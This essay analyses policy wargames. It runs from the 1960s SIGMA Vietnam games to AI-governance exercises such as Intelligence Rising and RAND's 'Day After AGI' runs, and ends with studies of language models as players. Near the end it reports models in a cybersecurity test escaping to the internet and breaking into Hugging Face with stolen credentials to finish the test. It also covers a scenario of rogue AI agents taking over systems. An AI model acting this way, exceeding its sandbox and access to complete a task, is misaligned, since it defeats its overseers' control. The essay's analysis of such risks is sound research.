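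The main insight was also available without a game. Ford's *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers* recounts that a group of officials under Robert Johnson of the State Department studied the bombing plan by conventional means and finished on 1 March, five weeks before SIGMA I. They concluded that bombing would probably not make North Vietnam call off the war, and warned that failure might do the United States more harm once it had committed itself more deeply. The game may have made the problem more vivid, which fits what Barringer and Whaley found at MIT, but it is hard to name an important insight that came first from the game.

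### Why the games changed so little

Ford wrote that SIGMA I "apparently" had no effect on planning. After the game, he and a CIA colleague sent John McCone, the agency's director, a memo attacking the "facile assumptions" about bombing they had heard from other players, but they got no reaction. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results got past Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, to President Johnson.

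The games did affect some people, or at least gave them an argument. George Ball, the under secretary of state, asked Secretary of State Dean Rusk why the government was considering air attacks after a game had shown that they were ineffective. Rusk apparently did not answer. Ball also cited the earlier study in a long critique of the war that October.

Schneider and Ganz also say that the games made McCone less confident about bombing and escalation. Ford's evidence makes this doubtful. In May 1964, a month after SIGMA I, McCone was urging that if the United States attacked the North, it should "go in hard". In early 1965 he still thought that any bombing should be sudden and large-scale. He had serious doubts about the war, but the games do not seem to have turned him against air power.

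Schneider's explanation is that games influence people who have not yet made up their minds, and McNamara largely had. The Johnson study reached a conclusion similar to the games' by ordinary analysis and had no more effect, which supports this explanation and suggests that the format of the advice was probably not the problem. Schneider also mentions the historian H. R. McMaster's theory that the administration used the SIGMA games partly to make the Joint Chiefs feel involved in decisions. If that is right, some of the people who arranged for senior officers to play had a purpose that did not depend on the results.

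### Running a game more than once

Whether a game can produce a research finding depends on the kind of finding. In a 1961 passage quoted by Green, Schelling argued that straightforward analysis cannot map every possibility in a crisis, and that playing the crisis out reveals some of those it misses. One game can be enough to find a move that nobody had thought of, which planners can then examine by other means. But a claim that bombing will probably fail needs more than one game, because a different set of players might have produced another result.

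The MIT respondents wanted the same problem played many times, by standardised groups, with a standard scenario and a standard role for the control team. They cared most about standardising the control team's role. When Barringer and Whaley asked what had been unrealistic about the games, 51 percent named the control team's handling of events, far more than gave any other answer.

Green's experiments suggest that forecasts improve when a game is run several times and the results are combined. A single role-play was wrong 38 percent of the time on average, which is a reason for caution in drawing conclusions from one large game. But the most common result from all the role-plays of each conflict was right in seven cases out of eight. The game theorists' most common forecast was right in only three.

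Repeating the role-plays helped because the groups made different mistakes, which partly cancelled out, but repetition does not correct a mistake that every run shares. If the SIGMA control teams had badly overestimated North Vietnam's endurance, six years of games could have kept producing the same wrong answer. The consistency that Schneider and Ganz describe is therefore some evidence that the outcome did not depend on who was playing, but much weaker evidence that the control teams had judged North Vietnam correctly.

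University researchers have since taken up the idea of repeated games. In the Hoover interview, Schneider describes groups at MIT and Berkeley that repeatedly run games on a narrow question, using methods from experimental design. Unlike Averch and Lavin's three crisis games, these let researchers change one feature of the scenario, hold the rest steady, and attribute a difference in what the teams do to that feature.

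Running a game hundreds of times makes it less realistic, a problem Specht noticed at RAND in the 1950s. Sessions have to be short and questions narrow, and the control team can't improvise differently each time without spoiling the comparison. Schneider's group is also experimenting with language models that play the opposing side, which makes it easier to add runs. In SIGMA, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs played the Viet Cong. A model could take that role in every run, but researchers still have to find out whether it would play it any better than he did.

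## Exercises on the governance of advanced AI

Designers of exercises on advanced AI have less precedent to draw on than the SIGMA control teams, who could look back at earlier bombing campaigns when they estimated North Vietnam's endurance. Many of the AI scenarios involve artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, though experts disagree about the definition. The game Intelligence Rising keeps the rival teams of a political-military game and adds rules for how technology advances. RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises instead put all the players on the same side.

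### Rules for a race

Intelligence Rising began in 2017 as free-form role-play among researchers at Oxford and Cambridge, who turned it into a structured game in 2019. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues describe the version they ran from 2020 to 2024. Four teams, usually of two or three people each, play the United States, China and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. A facilitator acts as the control team.

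A turn covers about two years. Each team chooses two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of, and divides its research effort among AI projects. The teams choose without knowing what the others are doing, and they can keep their actions or research secret.

Technology advances along a "technology tree", a chart of which discoveries depend on which. It has two lanes, one for AI that handles language and models the world, and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Teams move up through four levels by doing research. At the top level, a team can build "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as the industrial revolution did. New capabilities also create "concerns", such as disinformation, which reduce global stability if nobody deals with them.

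The facilitator resolves all the moves at once, using each team's budget and its scores for soft power, hard power and cyber power. Suppose Alphabet is secretly working on an advanced system and the Chinese team orders a secret operation to steal it. The facilitator considers each side's cyber power, rolls dice and shares the result privately. If the theft succeeds, China may catch up in a single turn.

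Some moves face extra obstacles. If the US team tries to nationalise a company, for example, the facilitator can require another roll to see whether Congress or the courts obstruct it. When a team deploys radically transformative AI, a final roll decides whether the system is safe. Teams can prepare for this by researching safety, but that takes effort they could have spent on building the AI before their rivals.

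### What happened in 43 games

Three facilitators ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024 and identified twelve recurring patterns. The companies almost always raced each other, and they stressed safety to governments while often neglecting it themselves. They usually sided with their own country, which produced an American and a Chinese bloc. Spying was widespread, and a theft late in the game could wipe out a lead built over several turns. In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its system. Agreements to slow down or develop the technology jointly were rare, and at least one party usually broke them.

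No team delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitators explicitly offered this choice in almost every game and many players were already worried about AI safety before they played.

Some of the other patterns follow partly from the rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, so it is not surprising that governments fell behind. The facilitators also found that nationalisation was easier in China than in the United States, but they had made the American team pass extra checks. They call it unacceptable that humanity's survival so often depended on a dice roll, but they had added the dice rolls to the game themselves.

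The players' refusal to delay is more informative because the rules allowed them to wait. But the game has victory conditions, and players who want to win a two- or four-hour game may take a risk they would not take with real lives.

The facilitators also report that players usually portrayed China as at least as careful about safety as the United States. Most players came from Europe and North America, and many were less comfortable playing Chinese actors than Western ones, so the pattern is evidence of how these players imagine China. Bloomfield had raised the same problem about Americans playing the Soviet Union. Yet the facilitators write that running the games made them "more accepting" of China winning an AI race if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states, even though the games seem to have given them no new information about China.

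The records are also thin. Facilitators filled in a documentation form for only 17 of the 43 games, and the write-up gives no count for most patterns, only words such as "often" or "usually". The same three people helped design the game, ruled on the moves and wrote up the results, and exchanged lessons along the way. A fourth author, who had not facilitated any games, had each of them list their observations separately before comparing them. This made it harder for one person's memory to dominate but could not remove any bias that all three shared. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these limits and want other teams to build and run similar games.

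### One side of the table

In a "Day After AGI" exercise, ten to sixteen people usually play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president in a crisis. The facilitator plays the national security advisor. Nobody plays China, an AI company or the AI itself, which makes this a tabletop exercise.

RAND developed the "Day After" format in the 1990s for crises involving nuclear weapons and, later, attacks on computer networks. Participants dealt with a future crisis and then returned to the present to discuss what the government should have done beforehand. Some of the AGI exercises keep this last step, which RAND calls backcasting.

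*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which RAND held over two months starting in spring 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The fourth run was the only one in which all the participants were officials.

The first turn opens with a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. An expert briefs the group and answers its questions, and the group then discusses what to recommend to the president.

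All four groups tried to work out who was behind the attack, because the possible responses conflicted. If China was responsible, participants considered the attack an act of war and wanted to move forces to deter it elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted China in an international coalition. If an AI agent was acting on its own, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks.

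Participants therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. They also wanted to shut down vulnerable machines but did not know which ones these were or whether the government could shut them down.

The second turn takes place a week later, after investigators have confirmed that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, and nobody knows their goals. Every group now favoured cooperating with China and looked for ways to counterattack. Their ideas ranged from cutting off an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and internet networks it would need to coordinate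 a response. In the two groups that discussed the public's role, participants disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines.

The recommendations came out of these frustrations. Participants wanted the government to be able to analyse an unfamiliar AI system and trace an attack quickly. They also wanted backups for critical infrastructure, secure communications, a back channel to China and a plan for shutting machines down selectively.

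The scenario probably made tracing attacks look especially important, because RAND withheld the culprit's identity in the first turn and revealed it in the second. But the point about conflicting responses doesn't depend on that choice and is the most useful result of the exercise. The exercise provides less support for the rest of the list, because RAND had written the second turn in advance. The agents spread regardless of what the group decided, so the exercise didn't test whether a shutdown plan or a back channel would have helped.

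### Different crises, different advice

In a second *Infinite Potential* report, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) cover a scenario called Two Moonshots. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report on Viral Uplift, which had 119 participants.

| Scenario | Runs | Crisis | What participants wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | AI agents attack computer systems and machines | Rapid analysis of AI systems, tracing of attacks, selective shutdown |
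| Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year, then a US company says it has got there and asks for government help | Ways to check technical claims and work with AI companies |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | An AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons | Biological surveillance and early warning |

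Participants' advice mostly depends on the threat they are given. A group that faces a pandemic asks for early warning of pandemics, but that does little to show whether the government should spend its money on early warning or on protecting power stations. To compare those priorities, RAND would have to make participants choose between them.

Attitudes to China also depended on the scenario. In Robot Insurgency, every group wanted China's help once it learned that a rogue AI was attacking everyone. In Two Moonshots, where China was a competitor, the participants most worried about falling behind wanted to speed up American AI or hinder China's, while those most worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Robot Insurgency therefore isn't good evidence that American officials would turn to China in an AI crisis.

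Participants in exercises on different crises did not trust their ability to judge what an AI system could do. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the same concern from "Day After" exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals were exploiting an AI model whose developer the government had publicly funded, and officials had to rely on that developer's own account of the risks. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable model that anyone could download, so the government lost most of its leverage. The officials wanted independent experts who could evaluate such models. Because this concern recurred, it is better supported than the other findings, although RAND helped to design all four scenarios and left participants short of technical information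 in at least three of them.

### Cheap repetition, no opponent

By about October 2025, RAND had run its AGI exercises 52 times, using nine scenarios, according to Rich Girven of RAND. The latest figure, on RAND's web page *"Day After" AGI Games*, is "hundreds".

The 52 runs took just over 1,400 player hours. RAND's fourth political-military game in 1956 probably took about as many, since nine people played governments nearly full-time for a month. For the same player time, RAND can now hear from dozens of groups, including senior officials who could never spare a month. Participants don't need to prepare, and two hours is a fairly realistic length for a crisis meeting at the White House.

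The drawback is that nobody tries to defeat the group's plan. In Two Moonshots, some participants recommended an understanding with China, but there was no Chinese team to reject it, demand something in return, or agree and then cheat. Nor did anyone retaliate against those who wanted to hinder China's progress. In Intelligence Rising, by contrast, players found out that the other side could steal their research or secretly break an agreement, although the dice and the facilitator influenced how often this worked.

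Repeating the exercise can't make up for the missing opponent, because every group may overlook the same Chinese response. Repeated runs are better for finding out which questions officials ask first and where they disagree.

### Ruling on an unknown technology

RAND's referees in the 1950s knew from Hiroshima and from weapons tests what a bomb would do to a city, although they had never seen a nuclear war. The control team in an AGI exercise has no comparable case to draw on. If a player orders the military to destroy a data centre, the team has to decide whether the AI has already copied itself elsewhere. A player who has built the most capable system may say that it can now break every code or design a new weapon. The team can't look up whether this is true, and if experts disagree, one may be no more reliable than another.

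Intelligence Rising's facilitators found it hard to rule on moves in real time, both for this reason and because they needed to know about AI research, business strategy and international relations. They sometimes ruled differently on the same kind of action, including nationalisations and the safety of advanced systems. The technology tree and the dice make rulings more consistent, but somebody still has to choose the order of discoveries and the odds, as somebody had to choose the death toll in the 1950s bomb table.

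The "Day After AGI" exercises mostly avoid the problem because nobody rules on the players' moves. Smith and colleagues plan to give future groups some of the capabilities that earlier groups asked for, such as rapid tracing of attacks. This would bring the problem back, because RAND would have to decide how well those capabilities work against an AI that nobody has encountered.

### Have events confirmed any of this?

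Nobody appears to have published a systematic comparison of these exercises' findings with the events of 2026. One event that year came close to the premise of Robot Insurgency. In July, OpenAI revealed that models undergoing a cybersecurity test had reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to *Red Kraken*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, the models used stolen credentials and previously unknown vulnerabilities, and broke in to complete the test.

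This makes the scenario's starting point more plausible, but RAND's writers had supplied it, so it wasn't a prediction by the participants. The incident also didn't test the exercise's main finding, because the participants faced an unknown attacker and then an AI whose motives were unknown. In the incident, the models' developer explained what had happened, and the models had an identifiable goal.

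Intelligence Rising has a mixed record of anticipating AI development up to 2024. Its designers made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, partly to surprise players, and later judged the faster pace more accurate than their own forecasts. But they gave the leading roles to big technology firms, and they acknowledge that smaller start-ups went on to produce many of the most innovative systems.

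AI 2027, a scenario published by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in April 2025, describes a race between the United States and China in which China steals an American company's model. The writers drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, along with trend forecasts and comments from more than a hundred people. The exercises helped them think through how governments and companies might react to each other. Any resemblance between the scenario and what happens in games can't show that the players were right, because it is partly a result of using games to write the scenario. Players who have read AI 2027 may also bring its plot into later games.

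### Language models as players

If language models could stand in for people, a designer could add an opposing team to every exercise at almost no cost. In an early test, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models that are now several generations old with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, with students at American universities. The students had played four simulations, about the Arctic, the Middle East, Taiwan and a wildfire in the United States. Each group represented one country or organisation and made one economic, one security and one political choice per round, from lists of three to six options. The models received the same background material and lists.

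In the first round, the models matched the students' choices between 25 percent (Grok) and 54 percent (Gemini) of the time. In the second round, which the wildfire simulation did not have, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 percent. This was hardly better than random guessing, which would match the students 17 to 33 percent of the time with three to six options.

Solopova and colleagues suggest that the models update their strategies differently from people as a crisis develops, but the prompt may explain the difference more simply. The students heard the results of the first round before they began the second, while the prompt asked each model for both rounds at once. It also asked each model to choose for all the actors, so no model faced an opponent whose plans it didn't know. The students may also be a poor basis for comparison, because another group of students might have chosen differently,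 and Pauly found that students played much less cautiously than senior officials.

The models' explanations are a more direct reason to doubt their usefulness as opponents. The explanations mostly cited stability, cooperation and reducing risk, and seldom used openly adversarial reasoning. A model that plays an aggressive government this way could make the other team's plan look better than it is.

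Yet models can also be extremely aggressive. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play 21 nuclear crisis games against each other or against copies of themselves. Both sides moved at the same time, with options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, note that the models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of these games. In Pauly's collection, human players used nuclear weapons in two of 26 games.

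The gap is very large, but Payne's study had no human players, and the people in Pauly's games did not choose from a list that offered nuclear strikes every turn. To find out how much of the gap comes from the models, researchers would have to give experienced officials the same crises and list that the models had.
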